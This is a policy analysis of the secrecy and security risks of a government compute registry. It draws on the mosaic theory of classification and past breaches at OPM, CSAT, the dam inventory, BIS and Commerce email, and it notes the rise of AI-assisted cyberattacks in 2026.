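American law has long allowed for the mosaic effect. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which Presidents Trump and Biden kept, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship." That added information must meet the normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

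To meet the normal standards, the information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must also fall into one of eight categories, which include economic matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure. Finally, an authorized official must be able to identify or describe how its disclosure could damage national security.

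A table that joins cluster sizes to the start dates of training runs could plausibly qualify for classification, even if neither column did on its own. Officials could not classify Epoch AI's map, because the government neither made nor controls it. Under the classification order, officials are not to classify information when there is significant doubt.

Training slides in the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act* use two invented employees to distinguish a compilation from a mosaic. In the compilation example, an intern named Ignacio gathers unclassified data on terrorism into one report, and his superiors notice a pattern in it that would harm national security if made public. In the mosaic example, Faisal, who answers public requests for records, has a log of tracking numbers with dates and geographic abbreviations.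 The log is harmless even as a whole, but a reader could combine it with public information to complete a sensitive picture. The slides call this the mosaic theory and base it on court decisions.

Most of those decisions come from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts classified ones. According to a Department of Justice guide to the act, courts have accepted mosaic arguments since at least 1980, when an appeals court compared scraps of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. In 2004 a judge agreed that harmless-looking FBI statistics could do damage when combined with public information. In a 2017 case the court accepted the State Department's argument that an expert could use a gap in an alphabetical list to predict which country belonged there.

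Totals can also reveal trends when compared over time. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004), a court deferred to the CIA's view that releasing budget information would give adversaries "too much trend information." A government could make much the same case for withholding quarterly chip counts.

In 1982 the FBI's director described a test called Operation Mosaic, which the appeals court recounts in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The bureau reviewed how someone could learn sensitive things about its work by combining innocuous records released under the Freedom of Information Act with records released at another time or with personal knowledge. The Navy has told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because it stores and transmits so much data, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

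### Pozen's criticism

David Pozen published the first detailed study of mosaic claims in 2005. Its abstract, in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, calls the theory "essentially valid," but Pozen objects that agencies apply it in ways that nobody can prove wrong and that are easy to abuse. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly says that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

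An agency that makes a mosaic claim says that an adversary might combine a record with other information, though the agency may not be able to say how. The requester can hardly rebut this without knowing what the adversary already has. The argument also has no natural limit, because almost any fact could matter in some combination. Agencies may therefore be drawn to it when they know their case for secrecy is weak, Pozen told WNYC Studios.

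Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, a case about deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks. The government closed a whole class of hearings to the public on mosaic grounds, without considering what each one might reveal. The court accepted this, paraphrasing the government's argument that judges could not see the mosaic for themselves. Pozen asked why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else.

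The usual reply is that intelligence agencies can best judge the danger of releasing a record, because they collect and analyze such fragments for a living. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that national security officials are in a unique position to see "the whole picture." A judge who orders the release of one harmless-looking page cannot know what a foreign intelligence service has in its files, and the agency may be unable to explain the danger in public without revealing the secret.

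Pozen accepts that courts should defer to agencies but thinks they should still review the claims. People always combine new information with what they already know, so in that sense every secrecy case is a mosaic case, and mosaic cases need no special treatment. By 2005 only one requester had defeated a mosaic claim under the act. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on searches that the FBI had carried out without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries would study the pattern and adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release.

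Judges can also accept the theory without giving agencies a blanket exemption. According to Lawfare, a federal judge in 2017 let the FBI withhold internal notes on how it had processed records requests, but only in individual cases where a skilled requester could piece together protected information.

The reply about expertise is strongest when the other pieces of the mosaic are also secret. Many claims about a compute registry would be easier to check. An official who wants to withhold regional chip totals can name the site they would expose, show the subtraction that reveals its chip count, and say how close the result comes to the true count. A judge can then compare that result with what Epoch AI has published. If the public figure is about as accurate, withholding the totals protects very little. But if the official fears that China will match the registry to customer records stolen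 from a cloud company, the evidence for that may be secret too. The judge can examine it in private, but the person requesting the records cannot respond to it.

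## The 2015 breach of US government personnel records

Villasenor cited the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), in effect the US government's human resources department. OPM keeps employment records and handles retirees' benefits, and in the 2010s it also ran background investigations for security clearances. Applicants filled in a 127-page form that covered topics such as arrests, debts, drug use and mental health. Between 2012 and 2015, hackers who probably worked for China broke into OPM's network and copied records on more than 22 million people.

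The most detailed account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year of interviews and document requests. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support it, mainly because of how it assigned blame.

### The two intruders

Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) dates the hackers' first access to July 2012. Nobody can say what they took during the next 17 months or so, because OPM kept too few logs of its network traffic. In November 2013 they took manuals that would help someone map parts of OPM's systems, according to IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM Hack*. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, called the manuals "keys to the kingdom."

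On March 20, 2014, a team at the Department of Homeland Security warned OPM that data was leaving its network. The traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., according to Tucker's *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016). OPM, together with the FBI and the National Security Agency, watched the hacker for about two months to learn their methods, rather than expelling them at once.

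During those two months, on May 7, a second intruder logged in with the genuine login details of an employee of KeyPoint, a company that carried out background investigations for OPM. OPM required only a password. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the intruder then installed malicious software and a back door, a hidden way into a network that bypasses the normal login.

OPM's staff missed this because they were busy with the first intruder, who was getting close to the clearance files. When that hacker installed keystroke-logging software on several database administrators' computers, OPM decided to stop watching and remove the hacker. On May 27, in an operation called the Big Bang, it reset administrators' accounts, gave new accounts to the users whose logins the hacker had stolen, and took infected systems offline. The operation did not remove the second intruder, who had by then been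 inside OPM's network for 20 days.

House investigators concluded that the two intrusions were "likely connected and possibly coordinated," according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach* (2016). The hackers had the same target and used similar methods at similar times. Nobody has shown that the first intruder was a decoy.

### What they copied and how OPM found out

| Date | Records | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
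| November 2013 | Manuals and other system documents | Unknown |
| July and August 2014 | Background investigation files | 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | 4.2 million people |
| March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million people |

The 21.5 million people in the investigation files consisted of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners, according to FedSmith's *Personal Data of 21.5 Million Individuals Stolen in Second OPM Data Breach* (2015). Most people in the personnel records must also have been in the investigation files, since the combined total was only a little over 22 million. OPM kept the personnel records in a Department of the Interior data center, which the hackers reached through the connection between the two agencies' networks.

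OPM noticed the second intruder on April 15, 2015, 343 days after the intruder entered its network. A contractor working for the agency traced outgoing data to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers," the real name of the comic book hero Captain America. OPM then ran a detection tool from the security firm Cylance, which found malicious software throughout the network.

Homeland Security's warning system, Einstein, had detected the first intruder but not the second. It compared traffic with a list of known threats, so it could not detect a new one. Once OPM supplied the technical traces of the second intrusion, officials loaded them into Einstein and searched its records of past traffic. That search revealed the theft of the personnel records, Homeland Security official Andy Ozment said at a hearing in June 2015 (House Oversight Committee, *OPM*, 2016, hearing transcript).

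The public learned the size of the loss in stages. OPM first announced about 4 million victims, then added the 21.5 million in July. It later raised its estimate for stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to about 5.6 million. The government finished notifying the people in the investigation files in December 2015, sixteen months after the hackers had copied them.

### The failures behind it

Two-factor login uses a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, as well as a password. Federal rules had long required it, but 99 percent of OPM's users needed only a password. If OPM had enforced this requirement by May 2014, a stolen KeyPoint password would not have been enough to log in.

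House investigators went further and said that two-factor login for remote users would have ended the intruder's access. That is doubtful, because OPM began introducing it in January 2015 and the intruder still took the fingerprints in March. The rollout may have been incomplete, but a hacker with a back door doesn't need to log in again. Two-factor login would probably have kept the second intruder out at the start, but done much less once the back door was in place.

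The agency's inspector general, an internal auditor partly independent of its management, had been reporting serious security weaknesses since 2007. For years, the office that owned each system employed the people responsible for its security. Many of them were not qualified in computer security and had other jobs as well. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) found that OPM had no full inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, and did not adequately monitor all its systems.

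The same audit found eleven major systems running without a valid authorization. An authorization is a formal finding, normally renewed every three years, that a system meets the security standards. A system without one hasn't been checked recently, though it may still be secure. According to Chaffetz, about 65 percent of OPM's other systems depended on two of the eleven.

On November 12, 2014, the auditors advised the director, Katherine Archuleta, to consider shutting down the unauthorized systems. She declined because retirees needed their benefits and employees needed their pay. At the hearing, she also pointed out that the hackers were already inside when she received the advice. By then they had taken the investigation files, but they had not yet taken the personnel records or the fingerprints.

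It is less certain than the House report suggests that better compliance would have prevented the breach. Michael Esser, who ran the audits, told the House Oversight Committee that he believed OPM's long record of failures had ultimately led to the breaches. Later in the hearing, Cummings asked whether any of the specific lapses had led to them, and Esser replied that he did not know enough about how the hackers got in to say.

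Archuleta testified that all OPM's systems now had authorizations. Esser expected the number of systems without one to rise, because OPM had paused authorization work while it rebuilt its network. The next audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, found that the number had risen to as many as 23.

### Why encryption would not have helped

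Members of Congress were especially angry that OPM had not encrypted Social Security numbers. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it works well against a thief who steals a disk or a raw copy of a database. But employees have to read the records to do their jobs, so the system unscrambles them for anyone who logs in with a suitable account, including a hacker.

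Ozment told the hearing that this had happened at OPM, so encryption would not have protected the data. Some of the systems were also too old to support encryption. They were up to 30 years old and partly written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960.

Ozment's argument depends on how much data each account can open. A KeyPoint investigator presumably needed only a few dozen case files at a time, not 21.5 million. If the system had given each investigator access only to their assigned cases, one stolen login would have exposed very little. But administrators usually have much wider access, and the committee could not establish exactly how the hackers first got in. Security experts had advised Cummings to assume that attackers are already inside, and so to isolate systems from one another and hide the parts of a record that a user does not need.

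### Known and suspected damage

The best-documented harm from the breach is financial. OPM signed a $21 million contract for 18 months of credit monitoring, according to the House Science Committee (2015). It covered the 4.2 million people in the personnel records, at about $5 each. The people in the investigation files were to get three years of identity protection. Congress extended this to ten years, with $5 million of insurance. The government bought this protection through a contract estimated at $500 million over five years, but any agency can use that contract, so the $500 million overstates the cost of the OPM breach alone.

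Archuleta resigned in 2015, and the agency's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, followed in February 2016.

The damage to intelligence work is mostly inferred. Krebs on Security recounts a September 2015 Washington Post report that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing. China could have identified them by their absence from OPM's files. If the report is right, the CIA lost the use of those officers in Beijing because it feared exposure, but the withdrawal doesn't show that China had identified anyone.

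Stolen fingerprints could do harm for longer, because people can't change them. The fingerprints of an intelligence officer traveling under a false name in 2040 may still match a set stolen from OPM in 2015. No such match is publicly known, but a successful one would probably stay secret.

The House investigators wrote that the intelligence value of the files could not be overstated and would never be fully known. If the value can never be fully known, it is hard to check whether it was that high. The loss was probably grave, given what was in the files, but the public record contains much more about what the hackers took than about what anyone did with it.

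A source in the intelligence community asked Krebs whether hackers who had moved around unseen for so long could also have tampered with the records, granting clearances to their own recruits. Krebs had heard no good answer by September 2016. There is no public evidence that this happened, but with so few logs, that is not very reassuring.

The government has been careful about naming the culprit. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China a "leading suspect." The House report linked the intrusions to Axiom and Deep Panda, two hacking groups that security firms have tied to China, but Chaffetz would say only that the attack came from overseas.

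### The Democrats' objections

Cummings argued that the majority had neglected the contractors' role. The second intruder used a KeyPoint login, and hackers had also stolen data from KeyPoint itself and from USIS, another company that did background checks for OPM. *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2016) lists weak security requirements for contractors among the investigation's most significant findings.

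The Democrats also defended Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded before the investigation began. They said OPM caught the second intruder with tools Seymour had installed, and that nobody in the intelligence agencies had noticed anything. OPM found the malicious software five or six days before a company called CyTech found the same software while demonstrating its product on April 21, 2015, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016). Reports had credited CyTech with discovering the breach.

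They seem to be right about CyTech, since the majority's timeline also gives the date as April 15. The point about contractors matters more for anyone designing a registry, because an agency that secures its own offices but neglects its suppliers leaves attackers a way in. That does not excuse OPM, which decided how contractors logged in and could have required a second factor. Two years later, *Information Security*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that OPM still lacked detailed instructions for reviewing the security checks on systems that contractors ran.

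### How far the analogy holds

A central compute registry, like OPM's files, would hold full records in one place, and a foreign state would want them. OPM's main job was personnel and BIS's is export control, and at both agencies security competes with that work for money and attention.

OPM spent $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, according to the House Oversight Committee's report, or about 33 cents for each person in the investigation files. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, spent $194 million, but that covered the whole department, and $71 million of it went to "shaping the cybersecurity environment" rather than to preventing or detecting attacks.

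The clearest difference is the size of the data. The 2024 draft would have covered at most 15 companies at first. If BIS had spent as much on protecting data as OPM did, it would have had almost $470,000 a year for each company's answers. It could also have stored them on new equipment, with no 30-year-old programs to maintain.

A small file is also quicker to steal, however. The hackers took the 21.5 million investigation files over about two months:

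21,500,000 ÷ 62 days ≈ 350,000 files a day

If each company's answers were about as long as one person's file, an intruder copying at that rate would have all 15 sets in roughly four seconds. The first warning at OPM was an unusual amount of data flowing out at night. Nobody would notice a few hundred pages, so the holder of a small registry would have to monitor who opens the records instead of the volume of outgoing traffic.

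A computing registry could also have fewer users than OPM's system. OPM's investigators, its contractors and agencies across the government all needed the files or contributed to them, and each account gave attackers another password to steal. A handful of officials could read 15 companies' answers, perhaps on a computer with no outside connection. They could also switch the system off if an auditor found a problem, which Archuleta felt unable to do at OPM.

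The OPM breach is a much closer precedent for a registry of individual chips, like the one the Chip Security Act would allow, than for the quarterly reports of 2024. Such a registry would have millions of rows and many outside users. Export officers, inspectors and perhaps foreign partners would want to consult it every day, and exporters would have to send in changes constantly.

OPM's records also stay useful throughout people's careers, while a schedule of training runs is out of date in weeks. But a hacker who stayed in a registry for 343 days, as the second intruder did at OPM, would receive three or four rounds of quarterly reports. The companies could not change their defenses until somebody told them about the theft. BIS could telephone 15 companies in an afternoon, but it would first have to discover the theft, and OPM took about eight months to discover that its investigation files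 had been stolen.

The stolen manuals are relevant to a registry's security field. The hackers took descriptions of OPM's systems before they took the data, which suggests that they valued such descriptions, as Villasenor's argument assumes. This sequence is weaker evidence that the manuals made the later thefts possible, because the second intruder got in with a stolen password and nobody has shown publicly that the manuals helped after that.

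The OPM breach shows that a foreign state can take a large, unclassified government database while auditors are warning about the risk. It can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is, because people remember OPM for how badly it went, and a fair estimate would also have to count the databases that nobody broke into. The breach also doesn't show that companies would keep the records more safely. At the hearing, Cummings showed a list of recent breaches that included the loss of data on 80 million people by the health insurer Anthem, 76 million by JPMorgan and 70 million by the retailer Target.

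Federal security has also improved since 2015. By the summer of 2016 OPM required two-factor login for all users, and a November 2025 audit by the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) described OPM's login controls as strong. It also found that OPM was still compiling a list of the software it runs. OPM had not finished writing the procedures for making and updating that list because it had canceled its software registry project.

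## Breaches of facility registers and of the export control office

A compute registry would mostly describe places and equipment, rather than people as OPM's files did. The US government has kept registers of dangerous or important sites for decades, and outsiders have reached at least two of them, one of chemical plants and one of dams. Hackers have also broken into BIS, the office most likely to run an American compute registry, and into the email of its parent department.

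### The chemical plant database

From June 2007 to July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security collected security information from chemical plants to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. A plant that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). High-risk plants also had to analyze their own weaknesses and submit a security plan. The 2024 BIS draft would have worked similarly.

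The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the database. The table draws on CISA's (2024) letter to the companies in the database and on The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

| CSAT record | Contents | Nearest field in a compute registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of stocks | Layout of the site, chemicals, quantities and containers | Site and cluster size |
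| Vulnerability assessment | Critical equipment and weak points, such as poor training or too few resources | Security measures |
| Site security plan | Alarms, barriers and computer defenses, existing or planned | Security measures |
| Personnel vetting | Names and birth dates of people with access to high-risk areas | None proposed |
| User accounts | Name, title, business address and phone number | Company contacts |

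Facility registers most closely resemble a compute registry in their records of security measures, which would be the registry's most valuable information to a thief. A company that fills in a vulnerability assessment honestly records the weaknesses an attacker should try first.

CISA also tells other federal agencies how to protect their networks. On January 19, 2024, it ordered them to guard against newly discovered flaws in an Ivanti product that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, later wrote that the agency had rapidly complied with its own order, including on CSAT. A letter from the Republican senator who pressed CISA about the incident reproduces her account (Grassley, 2025).

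On January 23, four days after the order, an intruder got into CSAT's Ivanti device and installed a webshell, a small program for running commands on a machine over the web. The intruder returned to it several times over two days. CISA learned of the breach on January 25 and 26 from a security researcher and one of its suppliers, and took the system offline. Someone had also used the same flaws to get into a second system, the CISA Gateway. Grassley worried that access to the Gateway could reveal how critical infrastructure operates.

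It is unclear whether the intruder read anything in CSAT. In June 2024 CISA told the companies that its completed investigation had found no sign that data had left the system or that anyone had gone beyond the Ivanti device. Two months earlier, Homeland Security had sent Congress a more cautious notice, which Grassley also reproduces. The department reported no evidence of copying either, but added that CISA could not disprove access or exfiltration "with a high degree of confidence" because CSAT was "antiquated" and gave investigators limited visibility. CISA left these caveats out of its letter to the companies.

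Both statements can be true, because if a system records little of what happens inside it, investigators will find no trace of a theft whether or not one took place. Two more months of analysis may have made CISA more confident but could not have recovered logs that CSAT never kept. In March 2025 Grassley was still asking whether the intruder had copied the personnel data.

CISA also offered the reassurance that it had encrypted the stored data with AES-256, a standard that nobody is known to be able to break. But investigators found copies of the keys inside the CSAT environment, where an intruder who got far enough might have taken them along with the data. According to the notice, the system's design would have hidden the keys from this intruder. That may well be right, but it depends on the intruder having stayed on the Ivanti device, and the evidence for that comes from the same poorly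 monitored system.

The evidence does not justify an accusation of theft, which seems less likely than not.

The intruder had about two days and would have had to get past the device and find both the data and the keys. Because many federal agencies used the same Ivanti product, the intruder may not have known at first what this device protected. CISA has not named a culprit. The notice to Congress said only that the tactics matched those in CISA's earlier warnings about state-sponsored hackers.

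The notice rated the risk as moderate, but the rating covered only harm to the 506,191 people whose details companies had submitted for checks against the terrorist watchlist, not harm to the plants. The notice also suggested that much of CSAT's other information might be publicly available. That is plausible for chemical stocks, but hardly for a plant's own list of its weak points.

CISA wrote to the companies on June 20, 146 days after discovering the intrusion, although it had briefed industry representatives separately. It had never collected addresses for the people it vetted, so it had to ask their employers to pass on the warning. A compute registry would at least list a contact at each company. But if the government took as long to notify them, an AI developer could spend five months relying on defenses whose details a thief had already read.

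### The dam inventory

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams, which in 2013 covered about 8,100 major dams. It recorded the dams' vulnerabilities and grouped the dams by how many people would die if each failed. In effect it was a ranked list of targets, much like the list of clusters that Villasenor feared.

In May 2013 the Washington Free Beacon, a news site, reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the inventory. SecurityWeek's *Military Database of U.S. Dams Compromised by Attackers* quotes a Corps spokesman who confirmed part of the story, saying that access to the inventory, including sensitive fields, "was given to an unauthorized individual" in January 2013. The Corps canceled the access when it learned that the person was not entitled to it.

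Unnamed officials said that the access had been traced to China and that the government had discovered it in April, about three months after it began. Nextgov's *Ultimate fear* reported concerns that China was preparing a cyberattack on the power grid, which many of the dams supply. The Corps did not confirm any of this, and neither account establishes what the user looked at or copied.

The Corps's wording suggests that the user did not have to break in. Someone seems to have approved an account, or given it more rights than it should have had. As at OPM, encryption would not have helped, and there was no software flaw to fix.

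A small registry could avoid this mistake fairly easily, because officials would know each of the few people with access. This would be harder for a registry of individual chips, because it would have many outside users. A smuggler's front company could apply for an account, and the registry's holder would have to judge whether the company was genuine, as export officers already must with chip buyers.

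### The 2006 intrusion at BIS

At 8:23 a.m. on July 13, 2006, a deputy under secretary at BIS arrived at work and could not log in because three failed attempts had locked the account. BIS staff traced the attempts to another of the bureau's computers, which had also tried to contact two suspicious internet addresses while its user was out of the office. They found two more infected computers that day.

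In *Statement for the Record*, Jarrell (2007), who managed infrastructure protection at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the number of computers known to be involved had risen from ten by July 24 to 33 by August 18. The 33 computers, all but one of which belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security, had tried to reach eleven suspicious addresses. Jarrell said that staff had searched eight months of firewall logs without finding out when the intrusion began.

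The bureau held "highly sensitive data" on American exports, according to a letter from the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee (Thompson 2006). Commerce said it had no evidence that the hackers had taken any. But one infected computer appeared to be preparing files to send out when staff isolated it. Nobody had been monitoring the other computers for this before July 13, so the hackers probably copied something.

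At an April 2007 hearing, James Langevin, the subcommittee's chairman, objected to Commerce's claim that it had not lost data. He pointed out that a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the secret is lost even though the owner still has the file (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Cyber Insecurity*, hearing transcript, 2009).

The response to the breach caused more visible disruption than the breach itself. Sipress reported in *Computer System Under Attack* (2006) that BIS had decided to replace hundreds of workstations because it could not trust the old ones. From September 1, it blocked employees from using the internet at their desks and set up a few separate computers for internet access. Mark Foulon, the acting head of the bureau, told staff that "Internet access in itself is a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate."

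A senior official admitted that these measures made it harder for BIS to deal with other agencies and with companies applying for export licenses. BIS gave up some access to protect secrecy, and the holder of a registry might have to make the same choice. If customs officers needed the registry to clear shipments, disconnecting it for a month could help smugglers more than the stolen records would.

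Commerce also divided BIS's network so that internet access, ordinary office work and the export control system ran separately. The same precaution would be sensible for a registry, though it would still need a way to receive information from companies.

Officials traced the attack to websites registered with Chinese internet providers, and one told Sipress that the sites "were owned by the Chinese" but did not say who in China was responsible. At the hearing, Donald Reid of the State Department, which hackers had also attacked that summer, pointed out that intruders cover their tracks, so finding that the last computer in the chain was in China did not prove that the Chinese government was behind the attack. Jarrell could not name the source either.

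Better security paperwork would probably not have kept the hackers out. The affected BIS system had been through the required security review, and Jarrell said the intrusion could have happened regardless, because the hackers used flaws that had no fix. Commerce as a whole received an F for security that year. Representative Zoe Lofgren said such grades seemed unrelated to how secure an agency was. The F was still a bad sign, and in 2007 Commerce was only starting to arrange two-factor login.

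The department also had trouble keeping track of its equipment. *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers* notes that in September 2006 the department reported more than 1,100 laptops missing since 2001. The commerce secretary said all of them had protections for personal information.

### The 2023 theft of Commerce email

In 2023 hackers read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes the export control office, BIS. The most thorough public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts. It links the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government.

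Storm-0558 could get into Raimondo's email without her password because it had obtained one of the secret keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens. Microsoft issues a token when someone logs in to its email service, and the mail system accepts the token as proof of identity if the signature shows it is genuine. With the key, Storm-0558 could sign tokens of its own.

The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process caused a major outage. A separate flaw let tokens signed with a consumer key open business and government mailboxes too, so the hackers could open essentially any mailbox on the service worldwide.

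The hackers broke into accounts at 22 organizations and more than 500 related personal accounts, including the official and personal mailboxes of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board does not give the number of emails taken from the Commerce Department or say whether the hackers opened any mailboxes at its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

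The State Department discovered the theft on June 15 because it had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a more expensive license. Commerce learned of the theft only when Microsoft reported it on June 23, which was 39 days after the hackers are known to have started reading email. Microsoft disabled the key the next day.

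Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the hackers got the key, including a spy inside the company and a quantum computer. By the time of the board's report, Microsoft still did not know which was right.

OPM could have stopped its second intruder by requiring a second login factor. Commerce had no such defense against Storm-0558, because a forged token bypasses the login. The board blamed Microsoft and concluded that the intrusion was preventable, but only Microsoft could have prevented it. A registry stored with a cloud company has the same weakness, however careful the registry's staff are. The registry's holder can reduce it by encrypting records with keys that the cloud company never has, but officials would then have to do more of the searching and sharing themselves.

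### Reporting by email

Less than fifteen months after the Commerce Department learned that hackers had been reading its secretary's email, BIS published the draft in which it told companies to email their quarterly notices.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so fifteen companies would have sent 60 a year. A company with nothing left to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so anyone reading the mailbox could also have seen which companies had stopped the activities they had to report.

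Companies were to send the detailed answers, including descriptions of their defenses, in a "form and manner" that BIS would prescribe later. BIS could have chosen something safer than email, but the draft did not rule it out. Officials might have found email convenient for the follow-up questions, which companies had seven days to answer.

The notices could also have helped a thief get developers' answers. A hacker who read a few months of correspondence between BIS and a developer would know who handles the reports, how BIS words its questions and when the next set is due. The hacker could then send the developer a convincing list of questions a day early and ask for the replies at a different address. Storm-0558 tried something cruder in 2023, when it began sending deceptive messages to get back into mailboxes almost as soon as Microsoft cut off its access.

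BIS could have used a web portal instead, which would have kept the notices out of ordinary mailboxes. But a portal has to be exposed to the internet so that companies can reach it, as CSAT's Ivanti device was, and attackers are getting faster at searching such systems for mistakes.

### Cheaper attacks in autumn 2026

Nothing public suggests that AI played a part in any of the cases above, but future intruders may well use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and private sectors on computer security, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

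The attackers use programs that direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in. Security testers wrote these programs to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, but anyone can now combine them with a cheap open model or with illegally resold access to a commercial model. Compared with a human hacker, the resulting agent works faster, searches more thoroughly, learns immediately from failed attempts and costs little to run at scale.

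The NCSC stresses that the weaknesses are old and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. One of its examples is a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI agent can find in minutes. The copies of encryption keys inside CSAT therefore look riskier than they did in 2024, because an agent would probably search everywhere it could reach, while a human intruder with two days might not have looked for them.

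The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) also warns that attackers are automating several stages of a break-in, from scouting the target to copying out its data. The campaigns have been going on since at least October, and their targets include government and law enforcement. The signs of an AI agent it lists include quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered login details. The FBI urges particular care with self-service portals and with systems that connect to partners and suppliers, both of which a registry that takes reports from exporters would probably need.

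The FBI did not name the attackers or the agencies they targeted. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some at federal civilian agencies, according to Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

The attack program Artex was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, so its use alone doesn't show who the attacker was. In November the FBI reportedly had a second breach involving its National Crime Information Center, and Russia denied intercepting Romanian government emails. These cases are more recent than the CSAT breach but less useful as precedents for a registry, because much less is known about who the intruders were or what they took.

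Cheaper attacks probably matter more for chip smugglers than for major intelligence services. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. A major intelligence service could already afford a team of skilled hackers for a target as valuable as a compute registry, but a smuggler probably could not. If an AI agent can do much of the work for a small fee, a registry of serial numbers has to withstand attacks from people who would previously have had to bribe an official.

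There is still little evidence of how large the change is. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the head of the NCSC warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency's public warning described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but gave no figure for it.

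AI helps defenders too. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. Today's attack agents also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so they are easy to detect if somebody is monitoring the system. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses are not yet reliable enough.

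Responding fast enough is the main difficulty for the holder of a small registry. In 2006 the Commerce Department took 36 days after finding the first three infected computers to find all 33. An agent that finds 15 companies' answers could copy them before anyone has read the first alert. The holder would need a system that blocks unusual access automatically, and officials would have to accept that it would sometimes block them.

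### The cases compared

The table includes the second OPM intruder for comparison.

| Case | Entry route | Data within reach | Time to discovery | Proved loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, 2006 | Flaws with no available fix | Export control office's computers | Unknown | None, though one computer was preparing files |
| Dam inventory, 2013 | Access granted to the wrong person | Vulnerabilities of about 8,100 dams | About three months, according to unnamed officials | Access confirmed, copying not shown |
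| OPM, 2014–15 | Contractor's stolen password | Personnel and clearance files | 343 days | Files on 21.5 million people, among others |
| Commerce email, 2023 | Forged login tokens | Mailboxes, including the secretary's | About 39 days | Access confirmed, amount taken not public |
| CSAT, 2024 | Flaws in an Ivanti device | Chemical stocks, weak points and security plans | Three days | None, but not ruled out |

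The entry routes have little in common, so no single defense would have stopped all five. A large theft has been proven only at OPM. For the two facility registers, which most resemble a compute registry, the public evidence shows that outsiders gained access or came close, but not that they took the records.

Like the OPM breach on its own, the table can't show how likely a breach is. To calculate a yearly rate, one would need to know how many comparable registers existed and for how long:

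yearly rate = breaches ÷ (registers × years)

Suppose the federal government had kept five such registers for the past 20 years. Counting the dam inventory and CSAT incidents as breaches gives a rate of 2 ÷ (5 × 20), or 2 percent a year for each register. A new register would then have about an 18 percent chance of at least one breach in its first ten years. With 50 registers, the rate would be 0.2 percent a year and the ten-year chance about 2 percent. Both register counts are invented, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which is closer to the truth.

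Raw incident counts don't help either. The government's computer emergency team recorded about 24,000 incidents in fiscal year 2006, but most came from the private sector, and they ranged from deceptive emails to malicious software.

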